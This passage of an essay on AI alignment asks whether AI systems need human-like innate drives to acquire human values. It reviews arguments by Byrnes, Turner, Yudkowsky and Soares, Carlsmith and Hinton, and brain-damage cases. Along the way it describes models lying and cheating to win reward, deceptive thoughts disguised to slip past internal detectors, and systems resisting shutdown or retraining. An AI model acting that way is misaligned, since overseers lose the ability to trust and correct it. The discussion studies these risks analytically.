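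A concept formed this way has no motivating force yet. A child could know exactly what her parents mean by "honest" and not care. Millidge thinks feelings attach to value concepts in two ways. First, people who act on approved values usually get praise and other rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning then attaches good feelings to those values. Second, feelings spread between concepts that a person has learned to associate, which Millidge pictures as lying close together in a space. Someone who favours policy X and constantly hears X and Y mentioned together will begin to favour Y, even if neither implies the other. He thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on unrelated political questions are correlated.

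Innate reward plays a limited part in this account. It responds strongly to hunger, cold and danger, but most people in rich countries seldom face these. Millidge argues that their primary rewards then become too sparse to determine what they should do, so they fall back on what their culture has taught them a person in their position should do. He predicts that cultural roles will be very powerful among comfortable people and will start to collapse when following them threatens basic necessities. Hunger strikers who starve to death for a political cause don't fit that prediction well, but they suggest that he has underrated learned values.

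Millidge also proposes that the cortex can influence the reward signals that train it. When a person sees a photograph of a snake, knowing that it is only a photograph can override the alarm from deeper brain regions. He suggests that a learned concept such as integrity could similarly produce its own reward whenever a person lives up to it.

A small change to the earlier update rule, V ← V + 0.1(r − V), shows how much this could matter. Under that rule, a taught value with no reward behind it almost disappeared within 22 trials. Suppose instead that the reward has an innate part, r₀, and a learned part proportional to the value itself, because someone who cares more about honesty is more pleased with herself for being honest:

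r = r₀ + bV

If r₀ is 0 and b is 0.9, each trial removes only a hundredth of the value, so 0.99²², or about 0.80, is left after 22 trials, though the value still fades eventually. If the innate part is just 0.05, the value settles where V = 0.05 + 0.9V. This gives V = 0.5, ten times the level that the innate reward would support by itself. Nobody has measured b in a human brain, so these numbers are only an illustration. But a weak drive and a strong learned response could together sustain a value that would otherwise fade or stay very small.

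Byrnes argued against Millidge that people who are neither hungry nor cold still want status, and that impressing one's friends is as much a primary reward as eating when hungry. Millidge, writing as beren in *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, agreed that status brings primary reward. He added that people usually gain it by fulfilling whatever values the people around them hold, so the same drive can produce very different conduct in different places. This is a large concession, because it means comfortable people still have plenty of innate reward. Millidge can still claim that the reward does not specify what they must do to earn it. Byrnes also doubted that words matter so much, since some people do little of their thinking in words. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he mainly meant abstract concepts, which people shape and pass on through language.

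Byrnes also made a concession in the same discussion. He wrote that his social drives and circumstances had once led him to think it good to act with integrity, but that this value was now "installed inside me, not just a means to an end." He feels some pull towards integrity even when he is certain that nobody will catch him, though not always enough to act on it. This fits Allport's theory, but it is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's own view that the brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward, unless thinking of his own integrity still rewards him. Imagined approval could supply that reward, but it would then be difficult to tell his theory from Allport's by observing honest people.

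Learning can also guide behavior without attaching a feeling to anything. Charlie Steiner, replying to Millidge, points out that a person may do something only because her mental model represents that option so much better than the others that they never occur to her. For example, a surgeon's training may keep her from even thinking of going home halfway through an operation, in which case she needs neither a drive nor a learned value to reject the idea.

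### Shard theory and the limits of the genome

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give learning almost as large a role, but they start from reward. They set out shard theory in a series of essays in 2022, according to *The heritability of human values*, a critique of the theory from behaviour genetics. In their account, as in the earlier example of visiting a friend, reward strengthens the thoughts that came just before it. Over the years these thoughts form clusters, or shards, each of which influences decisions in situations like those in which it formed. One shard might lead a mathematician to visit her friends, another to finish her proofs, and a third to win arguments at conferences. Her innate rewards helped to form these shards, but she now acts on the shards themselves rather than on a calculation of future reward.

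The shards grew out of different experiences, so they may conflict, which would help explain why people so often act against the values they profess. Millidge accepts much of this but gives society a larger role. He thinks human values emerged from a long process of social construction, influenced by both innate drives and the practical demands of holding a large group together. For instance, a rule against theft might spread because groups without one break up, whatever shards people had before.

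Shard theorists have a further reason to expect innate drives to be simple. Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that genes could not directly specify a drive that depends on a learned idea, even if evolution had favoured it. His example is the fear of death. To make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that triggers fear when someone thinks about death. That circuit would need input from the neurons that represent death. But a child forms the idea of death after she is born, from the funerals, dead pets and stories she happens to encounter, and there is no reason to expect it to occupy the same neurons in her brain as in her brother's. Her genome was fixed before any of this happened, so it cannot specify which neurons the circuit should connect to.

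Turner compares this to an engineer looking inside a trained neural network for its concept of a tree. The concept may well be there, but the engineer cannot tell from the network's design where it formed during training. Turner infers that a great many human values and biases cannot be hardcoded.

The limit does not apply to signals from the tongue, skin and gut. Their nerves follow routes that genes largely lay down, so a circuit can respond to sugar, pain or a full stomach without any learning. It can also respond to crude patterns that the early senses pick out, such as two dark spots above a third, which is roughly what a face looks like to a newborn. A drive can therefore specify that sweetness is good, but not that justice or tenure is, because nothing with a predictable location in the brain stands for either. People's desires for abstract things must come from learning that builds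 on simpler signals.

A commenter on *The heritability of human values* notes that humans have about 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or four billion synapses per gene. The commenter guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything that one adult likes would take millions or billions. The genome can't list adult desires one by one, but this arithmetic does not rule out a few important exceptions, because a short genetic rule can govern a vast number of connections.

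Turner's argument leaves open a less direct method, in which genes might identify a concept by examples instead of by location. For instance, they could supply a few rough templates of a tree and, once the brain had developed, strengthen the connections from whichever neurons responded most to things that matched the templates. No brain is known to do this for trees, but Byrnes proposes a similar process for the concept of a person.

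### How an innate signal can attach to a learned concept

Byrnes also argues that status itself is too abstract to be an innate goal, for much the same reason that Turner gives about death. His solution, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, works much like his Thought Assessors. A crude innate detector in the brainstem, which responds to human faces, voices and touch, trains a second detector on the concepts in the cortex, until just thinking of someone in pain can trigger an innate reaction. The genome doesn't have to specify where the concept is, because the second detector learns to find it.

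The arrangement would fail if the second detector learned all the time. Suppose a woman often thinks about her brother, who lives abroad. Each time, the crude detector finds no face and no voice. If the second detector treated this as a correction, it would learn that thoughts of her brother do not indicate a person, and her concern for him would fade the longer he was away. Byrnes therefore proposes that the second detector learns only when the crude detector has found someone. The rest of the time, it still responds to thoughts but does not change.

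Byrnes illustrates the result with an imaginary series of bargains. An all-powerful being offers to prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV if he will let a speck of dust into the eye of an alien so distant that no signal from it could ever reach him. He accepts. The offers get worse, and by the tenth day he can have a small bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the suffering is as unpleasant to him as a stubbed toe. The crude detector would not respond to these aliens even if he met them, since they need not have faces or voices. His concern depends on what the trained detector has learned to respond to.

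A commenter suspects that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep accepting the offers, and that the police and dependence on other people do more than social instincts to restrain antisocial behaviour. Byrnes largely agrees. He says he cites human kindness to prove that such minds are possible, not to claim that most people have them.

If these detectors exist, innate drives can respond to abstract ideas, contrary to the strongest conclusion one might draw from Turner. This is compatible with Turner's more limited claim that genes cannot hardcode the ideas themselves. The second detector learns from the people a child meets and the concepts she has for understanding them, so different childhoods would train it differently. Byrnes's mechanism also explains, as Allport did not, how a learned response could last without further reinforcement, because learning stops when there is nobody around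 to learn from. That would protect a person's compassion while she is alone, but not necessarily her taste for rigorous proofs.

### Slavery and the late arrival of universal compassion

In a historical objection to the same essay, a commenter whose views resemble Millidge's argues that culture and reasoning, more than innate social instincts, create much of the morality that would matter in a powerful AI system. Until the 18th century, the commenter writes, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people lived among slaves and saw them suffer every day. Few people today object to eating meat. Utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should promote the welfare of everyone affected by an action, counting each equally, arrived late and requires a kind of compassion that the commenter calls "profoundly unnatural" to human instincts. Yet some people now feel its demands viscerally, and the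 commenter suggests that they learned it as an idea before they came to feel it.

Aristotle reported that even in ancient Greece some people considered slavery unjust, and enslaved people knew what was wrong with it without learning it from philosophers. In China, Mozi urged people to care for strangers as they cared for their own families more than two thousand years before the first utilitarians. Still, general opinion did shift substantially. British attitudes to slavery changed enormously between 1750 and 1850, far too fast for genetic change to be responsible.

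Slavery is a particularly good test of the innate account because slaveholders saw slaves' faces and heard their voices up close every day, which should have triggered any innate detector for human beings. If slaveholders still felt little compassion, the detector was not enough to produce it. Byrnes can explain this, since his proposed circuit responds differently to friends and enemies, and people may feel little, good or bad, toward someone they have no regard for. But people mostly had to learn whom to regard as a friend, an enemy or property. His mechanism therefore relies on culture to explain the difference between an abolitionist and a slave trader.

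In his first reply, Byrnes extends his account of imitation to culture as a whole. He thinks people absorb their culture because innate drives make them want to. If he is right, this is a fair correction to Millidge's comparison of the brain with a language model. His account explains why a young woman in 1790 might take up the cause of a preacher she admired, but not why the preacher opposed slavery when his grandfather, with the same kind of drives, might have preached in its favour.

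He also replies that "profoundly unnatural" goes too far. Every moral movement, in his view, draws on at least one feeling that people find innately motivating, such as compassion, a sense of justice, spite, righteous indignation, the desire for power over others or curiosity. Effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available, draws mainly on compassion, and xenophobia draws on something equally innate. No comparable movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, a goal that no innate feeling supports.

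The absence of leaf campaigners is some evidence that human concerns have limits, but less than it seems, because Byrnes's list is so broad that one could trace almost any movement to something on it after the fact. People can also learn to care about this sort of arithmetic. In Russia, a bouquet for a friend should have an odd number of flowers because even numbers are for funerals, and a visitor who brings a dozen roses may cause discomfort. Byrnes would presumably attribute the discomfort to grief or fear of giving offence, probably correctly, but nobody could have predicted the rule from either feeling. To test his claim, one would have to name in advance the causes that innate feelings could never support, and then look for societies that had taken them up.

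Byrnes is more convincing about indifference. The critic treats centuries of callousness as evidence against innate compassion. Byrnes replies that callousness needs no special explanation, because a system trained by reward will be indifferent to anything its rewards do not concern, as he is to the number of leaves on a tree. An explanation is needed for why people ever care about suffering that does not affect them. A thousand years in which few people objected to slavery show that compassion can remain narrow, but not that the people who finally objected got their compassion from ideas alone.

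Byrnes had written that a human facing something completely new would think about it repeatedly, consult her social instincts and arrive at some feeling about it. The critic questions this too, pointing out that modern morality would look bad to an ancient Egyptian because modern people don't worship Ra. The Egyptian might come to accept modern views after enough reflection, but modern people would say so whether or not it was true. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about the matter wrongly. He had reason to doubt his view, because if people with the same instincts can reflect sincerely and reach very different values, the instincts may keep their motives recognisably human without determining which values they reach.

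### Drives as a condition and learning as a choice

Byrnes and his critic are largely answering different questions. Byrnes argues that people would not acquire values from their culture without innate drives. The critic argues that culture is the main influence on which values they acquire. Both can be true, just as people need an appetite to enjoy a meal, but appetite does not determine whether they eat rice or bread. Slaveholders and abolitionists had much the same drives, so those drives cannot explain why they disagreed, and their disagreement cannot show what people without those drives would have valued.

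Byrnes accepts much of this. In the discussion of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he grants that if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an indigenous people of the Amazon, the twin would probably have had quite different goals. He also says that where people's competing moral feelings finally settle may be "underdetermined." Millidge grants that status is innately rewarding. The two differ mostly in emphasis when describing an ordinary adult in an ordinary society.

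They disagree more about whether an adult still needs the drives once she has the values. Allport's theory implies that a scientist who lost her innate rewards at forty would go on caring about her work, while Byrnes's implies that she would gradually stop. In the equation with two kinds of reward, the outcome depends on b. If b were 0.9, the value would halve about every 69 trials once the innate part disappeared. It would last indefinitely only if b were 1 or above.

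Depression is the closest everyday example of this. Byrnes notes that depressed people may find things they used to enjoy unpleasant and stop wanting them, which is what he would expect if desires need continuing reward. Yet many depressed people also feel intense guilt about neglecting their work or their children, so they evidently still care about both. Guilt may depend on innate circuitry, and depression disturbs sleep, energy and thought as well as reward, so it is not clear evidence for either theory. It does suggest that people can stop enjoying something long before they stop believing it matters.

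## The view that AI systems can acquire human motives by another route

Even if people need innate drives to care about friends or reputation, an AI system might come to care about them in some other way. Some optimists accept most of what Byrnes says about the brain but argue that a machine can do without the brain circuitry behind those drives. One version of this argument is that people with human drives wrote the text that language models learn from, so a model that learns to imitate their writing may take on the behaviour those drives produced. The other is that designers could write rewards that do for a machine what social drives do for a person.

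### Copying people who had the drives

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes himself explains how the first route could work. He asks why a system acts skilfully, when random outputs would almost never succeed. He thinks a brain does so because of past and present rewards, whereas a language model does so mostly because people would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He calls the model's direct step from predicting a word to producing it the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and he thinks the model also picks up human-like desires, habits and beliefs this way, because they underlie the behaviour it copies.

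Byrnes illustrates the importance of pretraining with numbers he admits are made up. Before any training, a model might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of producing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on people's preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining thus multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, while the later steps together multiply it by 300, or about eight doublings. Measured in doublings, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement, although a user would notice the last step most.

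This is stronger evidence about where the ability came from than about the motives. Eight doublings are enough to select one in about 250 of the patterns that pretraining made available. If those patterns include both kind and callous characters, the later training could favour either.

Byrnes nevertheless concedes that imitation has made language models mostly decent. People who behave kindly in ordinary text usually don't betray their friends as soon as circumstances change, so a model that copies them acquires kindness that mostly lasts. In 2025 he found it implausible that the models were only pretending to be nice while scheming. He acknowledged that much of the text they imitate is fiction or raw data, and that models don't always generalise as a person would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, had made death threats to users.

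He also thinks later training can undo the benefit. To illustrate his categories with hypothetical numbers, suppose that of every 100 patterns of behaviour a model learns in pretraining, 40 are reliably kind, two are kind only until betrayal benefits the model, and 58 are grumpy or incoherent. Developers who reward pleasant answers will remove most of the 58. They can't separate the other two groups, which look the same in training, so the reliably kind patterns still outnumber the treacherous ones by 20 to 1.

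Now suppose developers reward success at difficult tasks, and the treacherous patterns succeed 1.5 times as often because they allow cheating. Each round of selection then divides the ratio by 1.5, and after eight rounds the treacherous patterns are in the majority. Byrnes expects such a shift partly because of theory and partly because users reported that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. But the outcome depends heavily on the tasks. If cheating never helps, the ratio stays at 20 to 1. Byrnes expects developers to slow the shift by fixing faulty tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can stop it.

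### Whether imitation is safe in itself

A system that only imitated people would avoid that later training. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a system would very probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept everyone's death if they had such control. A system that gained control and accepted everyone's death would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

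Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, one of which they trace to Yudkowsky. On that argument, a system may need a component that decides what to pay attention to in order to predict people well. The component's goal would be accuracy, which it could pursue better if it controlled the world's resources. They reply that the component would base its beliefs about what its choices do on their past effects, all of which occurred inside the computation and ended when the prediction came out. A theory in which its choices could also change the outside world would be more complicated and would explain the past no better, so the component would have no reason to take that theory seriously.

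This is a plausible answer to the fear that a predictor contains a hidden schemer, but it doesn't show that the imitator has human motives. The main argument would apply equally well to a system with no motives, as long as its behaviour resembled a person's. That resemblance also matters most, and is hardest to guarantee, when the system has enough power to take control. One reason nobody has taken control of humanity is that nobody has been able to. A million fast copies of an imitated person would be in a position no human has ever occupied, so the training data would contain no example of what a person does there.

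In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri makes a broader case for training. He imagines an AI system with something like a human childhood, including a loving family and other children to play with. He argues that its training data and procedure would matter more than its transistors or network design. He points out that accurate networks tend to form the same concepts, as when image classifiers repeatedly develop detectors for curves. He expects values to converge too, because they are built out of concepts.

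He even suggests that if octopuses had invented the transformer, they would have had reasonably human values by then, because they would have needed factories, computers and worldwide trade, and therefore cooperation on an enormous scale. But he admits that he still needs an argument connecting cooperation with human values, since a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also cooperate very well. He also doesn't expect AI systems to converge on human values in time, because he thinks they could become able to destroy people well before any pressure to cooperate made them wise.

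Byrnes objected in the discussion that the effect of a childhood on an AI system depends on how the system is designed to learn from it. A chess program raised in a loving home might wander about until it found a chessboard and then play against itself for ten years. If a system were trained purely to predict and its mother said "How are", it would finish her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" Hunger would never cause it to say "I'm hungry". If its designers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it would not help predict what other people say.

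Viteri replied that his system would write down its own state and actions and train on the observations that followed, rather than simply imitate. He expected it to act to make its surroundings more predictable. Byrnes answered with an example in which "A" is followed by "B" and ten random characters 99.9% of the time, and by a long row of Cs the rest of the time. A model trained on this data will follow "A" with "B", even though "C" would make everything afterwards much easier to predict. Viteri's proposal would therefore need something that ordinary next-word training doesn't supply.

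Part of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between nature and nurture. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture. But in Byrnes's account of the brain, innate rewards are part of the training procedure, so by Viteri's definition a baby's liking for company would count as nurture. Someone could accept that training matters more than hardware and still think human motives depend on a particular set of rewards.

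### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that motives come with the behaviour. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, another online supplement to their book, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict how each drunk in a bar will behave. She may become very good at acting drunk without getting drunk. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk might make her confuse one drunk with another. In the same way, a model that predicts what people write about psychedelic drugs should not end up thinking as if it had taken them.

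Humans sometimes predict anger by becoming a little angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works because one human brain makes a good template for another. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain, so they expect it to predict anger some other way. They conclude that if a company trained a model on nothing but humanity's kindest words, the result might move them to tears, but it "wouldn't be real."

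The actress example is a good reason not to infer a feeling from a performance. But drunkenness is an unusually favourable example for their case, because it makes people worse at nearly every mental task, including prediction, so training for accuracy would work against it. Caring about honesty doesn't obviously make anyone worse at predicting what liars will say, so the same training might not remove it. Their better argument is that a model must predict both cruel and kind people, so pretraining doesn't favour adopting any one person's motives.

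An optimist can accept this and say that the motives belong to the character that developers later select, and that this character produces nearly everything the model does. The actress has motives from her life offstage, such as her career and her friends, and they will eventually affect how she behaves. Nobody has shown that a language model has anything equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that something not very human underlies the character, whereas Byrnes thinks the imitation is mostly genuine, within its limits. The important practical question is whether the character would behave the same way if it could gain a great deal by behaving differently.

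### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes's own objection is that imitation cannot take a system as far as developers want it to go. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, he claims that an AI system can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for actions that will bring about outcomes it wants. He calls the second method consequentialism. If language models continue to rely on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond human data, and someone will eventually build a different kind of system that can. If developers do take language models far beyond that data, they will have done it by making them consequentialist. He concludes that the most powerful systems will pursue goals in either case.

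He expects such systems to be ruthless by default because a search for ways to reach a goal covers any means that works. A system whose goal is to make its user happy may find that drugging the user achieves it. People who built game-playing agents in the 2010s saw harmless versions of this many times. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

Byrnes illustrates the limits of imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Like the mathematicians in his closed building, the models would need a way to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he thinks, their errors would build up until the process failed. They would have to keep what worked instead, and over the centuries that criterion would come to outweigh everything they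 had learned from people.

One commenter sees a gap in this argument. Humans in the box would invent things, so a model that couldn't would imitate them poorly. A full imitation would include whatever process people use to invent. People pursue goals when they invent, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless, and the imitation would include the effects of those instincts too. Developers might then get both human inventiveness and human restraint without working out how the brain produces either. The commenter was deliberately arguing the optimists' side, but personally expected that developers would probably make such systems ruthless by accident.

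Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but not how the person changes during that month. Training a model on the diaries of a thousand such students would teach it category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject that did not exist yet.

The commenter wondered whether people who could remember only the last hour might still invent things by taking careful notes. Byrnes thought they couldn't. He imagined capable adults from before linear algebra was invented, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. However good the notes became, he argued, nobody would have time to learn the existing concepts well enough to add to them. For the same reason, he doubts that a model could do centuries of science by rereading a growing pile of text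 without permanently changing its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

A second commenter agrees with Byrnes that the weights must change but disagrees about what could determine how they change. The commenter thinks developers could keep training the model's character throughout. If pretraining is one batch of data and the model then learns from 99 more batches of the same size, pretraining's share falls to 1% and keeps falling as the model learns more. But if a tenth of every new batch trains the model to keep its good character, the share of that training never falls much below a tenth. The commenter adds that people interpret new experiences in light of values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and that a model might check its own conduct in a similar way.

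A fixed share of the training may still lose influence, especially if the other nine tenths reward the model for getting around its scruples. But the proposal shows that Byrnes's two options may not cover every case. Another participant asked how anyone could know that there were only two, and the reply was that these are the only methods known to work. People also constantly learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor an obvious source of ruthlessness. Byrnes's argument is more convincing as a warning about what happens when success is the only criterion than as a proof that no other criterion could survive alongside it.

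The dilemma also doesn't rule out the second version of the optimists' reply. Byrnes doesn't think that pursuing goals always makes an agent ruthless. Humans pursue goals and mostly aren't ruthless, which he attributes to their evolved social instincts. A designer might be able to give a machine similar instincts.

### Writing rewards that work like social drives

Byrnes argues that if a designer penalised a goal-pursuing system for lying in order to make it honest, the system would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In much the same way, the robot with the secret reward button would come to want to be noticed following the rules.

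Suppose a lie brings the system a gain g, detection brings a penalty c, and the probability of detection is p. Lying pays whenever

g > pc

If the gain from lying, g, is 1 and the penalty for being caught, c, is 10, the system does better by lying whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 1%. A harsher penalty prevents more lies, but it also makes concealment more valuable, and no penalty gives the system a reason to be honest when it is sure nobody will find out.

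A reward that responded to the system's thoughts could add another cost, d, which applies as soon as the system plans to deceive someone:

g > pc + d

If g is still 1, lying is a bad choice whenever d is above 1, even if p is zero. In Byrnes's theory, Approval Reward supplies something like d in people. The same change could work for kindness. Rewarding a system for a user's smile encourages it to produce smiles, but a reward that depended on the system's own understanding of how the user felt might encourage it to care whether the smile was sincere.

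Byrnes calls writing such a reward an unsolved problem. The difficulty Turner raises about genes also applies here, because a programmer can't tell in advance where a trained network will represent deception or another person's distress. Developers of language models can avoid part of this difficulty by having another model judge answers against written principles, so they don't have to define honesty in code. But if that model sees only the answers, it still detects only outward behaviour.

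Looking inside the system brings back the problem that it may learn to avoid getting caught. If a detector penalises thoughts that look deceptive, training may produce deceptive thoughts that look like something else. Similarly, a man who would feel guilty about lying to his wife may tell himself that he is sparing her feelings. Human guilt works well enough in ordinary life despite such evasions, but a much more capable system might find many more of them. Designers would also have to choose which drives to copy. The circuit that Byrnes proposes for compassion also produces spite, and he has not yet worked out the human version in enough detail for anyone to copy the compassion without the spite.

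In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman tested a crude form of sympathy in two simple grid worlds. They had an agent imagine changing places with another agent, then combine the value of its own situation with the value it would place on being in the other's. This reduced the harm the agent did to others while pursuing its own rewards, and gave it a reason to avoid harm that didn't depend on anyone noticing. However, the agent judged the other's situation by its own standards, so it would have missed any harm that it wouldn't have minded itself. The researchers also told it where the other agent was, so it didn't have to find a person among its own learned concepts.

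### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known proposal of this kind came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton said in an August 2025 speech in Las Vegas that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". Hinton expects any intelligent agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and he doubts that people can dominate something much cleverer than themselves. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

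Hinton also said that most caring AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die. This resembles Byrnes's example of the campaigner who refuses a drug that would make him content. It is a fair reason to think AI systems would not remove the instinct deliberately, but a weaker reason to think they would not lose it by accident. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Hinton was questioning whether the instinct could last in systems able to rewrite their own code.

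Hinton's comparison supports Byrnes more than those who trust in imitation, because a crying baby can control its mother only if her brain already makes its crying hard to ignore. But Hinton has also given advice about upbringing. El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports him saying that kindness must be cultivated from the start. On the choice of training data, he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read with the diaries of serial killers. Neither the comparison nor the advice specifies what an engineer should reward, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) describes the proposal as theoretical.

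Even a faithful copy of maternal care might not be what people want. Mothers often favour their own children over other people's, and a good mother will overrule a toddler who wants to play in the road. An AI system that treated adults like toddlers might protect them well while letting them make few of their own decisions.

### How human-like the motives need to be

Both versions of the reply assume that a safe system needs motives much like ours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he reconstructs their argument, current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, the world that best satisfies those drives will be worthless to humans, and a superintelligent system will be able to bring that world about. He has some doubts about the first step, because language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean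 very early in training, so these concepts can shape their motives. The concept of genetic fitness could not shape human motives in this way during evolution, because humans acquired it only recently. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that AI systems' motives will be alien.

Carlsmith disagrees more firmly about the consequences of strange motives. They would be disastrous in a system that pursued its own long-term goals with enormous power, but even slightly flawed human motives might be disastrous in that position. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. They should refuse the action itself, as an honest person refuses to tell a lie today even if it would save her from telling five next week. Someone trying to minimise her total number of lies would tell it.

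An AI system can refuse in this way even if its motives are somewhat strange. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses, although pictures designed to fool them cause mistakes that no human would make. Carlsmith thinks strange AI motives might also be good enough, provided that they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations a system actually meets. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among many strange drives, at least one would probably make more power attractive. Carlsmith answers that a slight attraction is decisive only if taking power has almost no downside for the system. A strong aversion to the necessary actions, or to the risk of failing, could outweigh it.

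However, a capable system that refuses to lie may still find a route to power that requires no lies, and the more routes it has, the less any single refusal will protect people. Carlsmith accepts that this danger is real, and that strange motives make it worse because they are harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems more intelligent than people, and he hopes that earlier systems can help researchers find something better.

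But human motives would not remove the difficulty, since people with ordinary scruples also find ways to evade them. As Carlsmith notes, humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and the nearest equivalents for an AI system are shutdown and retraining. A system that acquired the full range of human motives might therefore resist correction more strongly than one whose motives were stranger but more limited.

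## What happens to people whose innate circuitry differs

If learning alone were enough to give people human motives, anyone raised in an ordinary home should have them whatever their biology, but if innate drives are also necessary, some people should lack ordinary affections even when their parents were careful.

A clean test would need people who were raised in good homes and learn normally but have abnormal innate rewards. Normal learning and abnormal rewards are hard to find together, because an injury or gene that changes what a person finds rewarding often also changes how they learn.

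### Brain damage in infancy

In 1999, neurologists in Iowa described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, before they were 16 months old. The first, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. Although her teachers thought her intelligent, she stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and had no friends. At 14 she entered the first of several treatment centres. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs.

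The second patient was a man of 23. Surgeons had removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He managed to finish school, but his behaviour got much worse without its routine. He ran up large debts, committed petty thefts, threatened people and neglected his child. Neither patient showed any guilt.

Both patients had grown up in stable middle-class homes, with college-educated parents who devoted a great deal of time and money to them. Their siblings were well adjusted. Both patients also performed normally on tests of memory, language and general intelligence. A simple theory in which children absorb values from good examples would therefore have predicted a much better outcome.

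However, the prefrontal cortex belongs to the learning side of Byrnes's division of the brain. Scans showed no damage anywhere else, so the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate rewards in his theory, were apparently intact. The cases therefore can't show what happens to a person who lacks innate drives.

The two patients' problem showed more clearly in a card game with four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but imposed penalties of $1,250 in every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card, with penalties of $250 in every ten, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the second pair and begin to sweat slightly when they consider a risky card. The patients kept choosing the losing decks and never developed this warning response, although they sweated normally at a sudden loud noise.

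The patients evidently still had an innate reaction to unpleasant experiences, but they did not develop the same reaction to the thought of them. In Byrnes's theory, the Thought Assessors normally make that connection. A girl without it might dislike a scolding while it lasted but feel nothing the next time she thought of stealing. The neurologists similarly suggested that the damage might have destroyed a part of the cortex that controls the reward and punishment system. If so, the cases support Byrnes indirectly, because good teaching failed with two patients whose brains could not connect what they learned with reward.

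Someone who thinks values are mostly learned could answer that the patients had never learned the lessons. When the neurologists gave them moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, the patients thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as a child of ten might. They also came up with few ways to settle ordinary disputes, such as which television channel to watch. They may have lacked moral knowledge as well as moral motives.

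People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still answer such questions in a laboratory, though they cope badly with real social situations. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 of them and found that they generally did not steal or attack people, and that their bad decisions usually hurt themselves. Decades of normal life before the injury seem to have had a lasting effect, as Allport would have expected. But their innate drives were probably intact, so these cases don't show that learned values can survive without such drives.

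The neurologists knew of only two earlier recorded cases of such early damage. Later work is consistent with their findings. *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) found that patients whose lower middle prefrontal cortex was damaged while they were growing up made more self-interested moral judgments. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes a patient, injured early in childhood, who thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy with psychiatric problems whose cortex had formed abnormally in this region before birth. These cases make coincidence less likely, but they all involve the cortex, so they have the same limitation as the first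 two.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Psychopathy may come closer to the missing test case. It is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, impulsive antisocial behaviour and a lack of guilt and empathy. Byrnes's theory could explain it as a weakness in Sympathy Reward and perhaps in Approval Reward. But many researchers thought psychopaths also failed to understand morality. In some experiments, adult psychopaths judged wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be as strictly forbidden as hitting the waiter.

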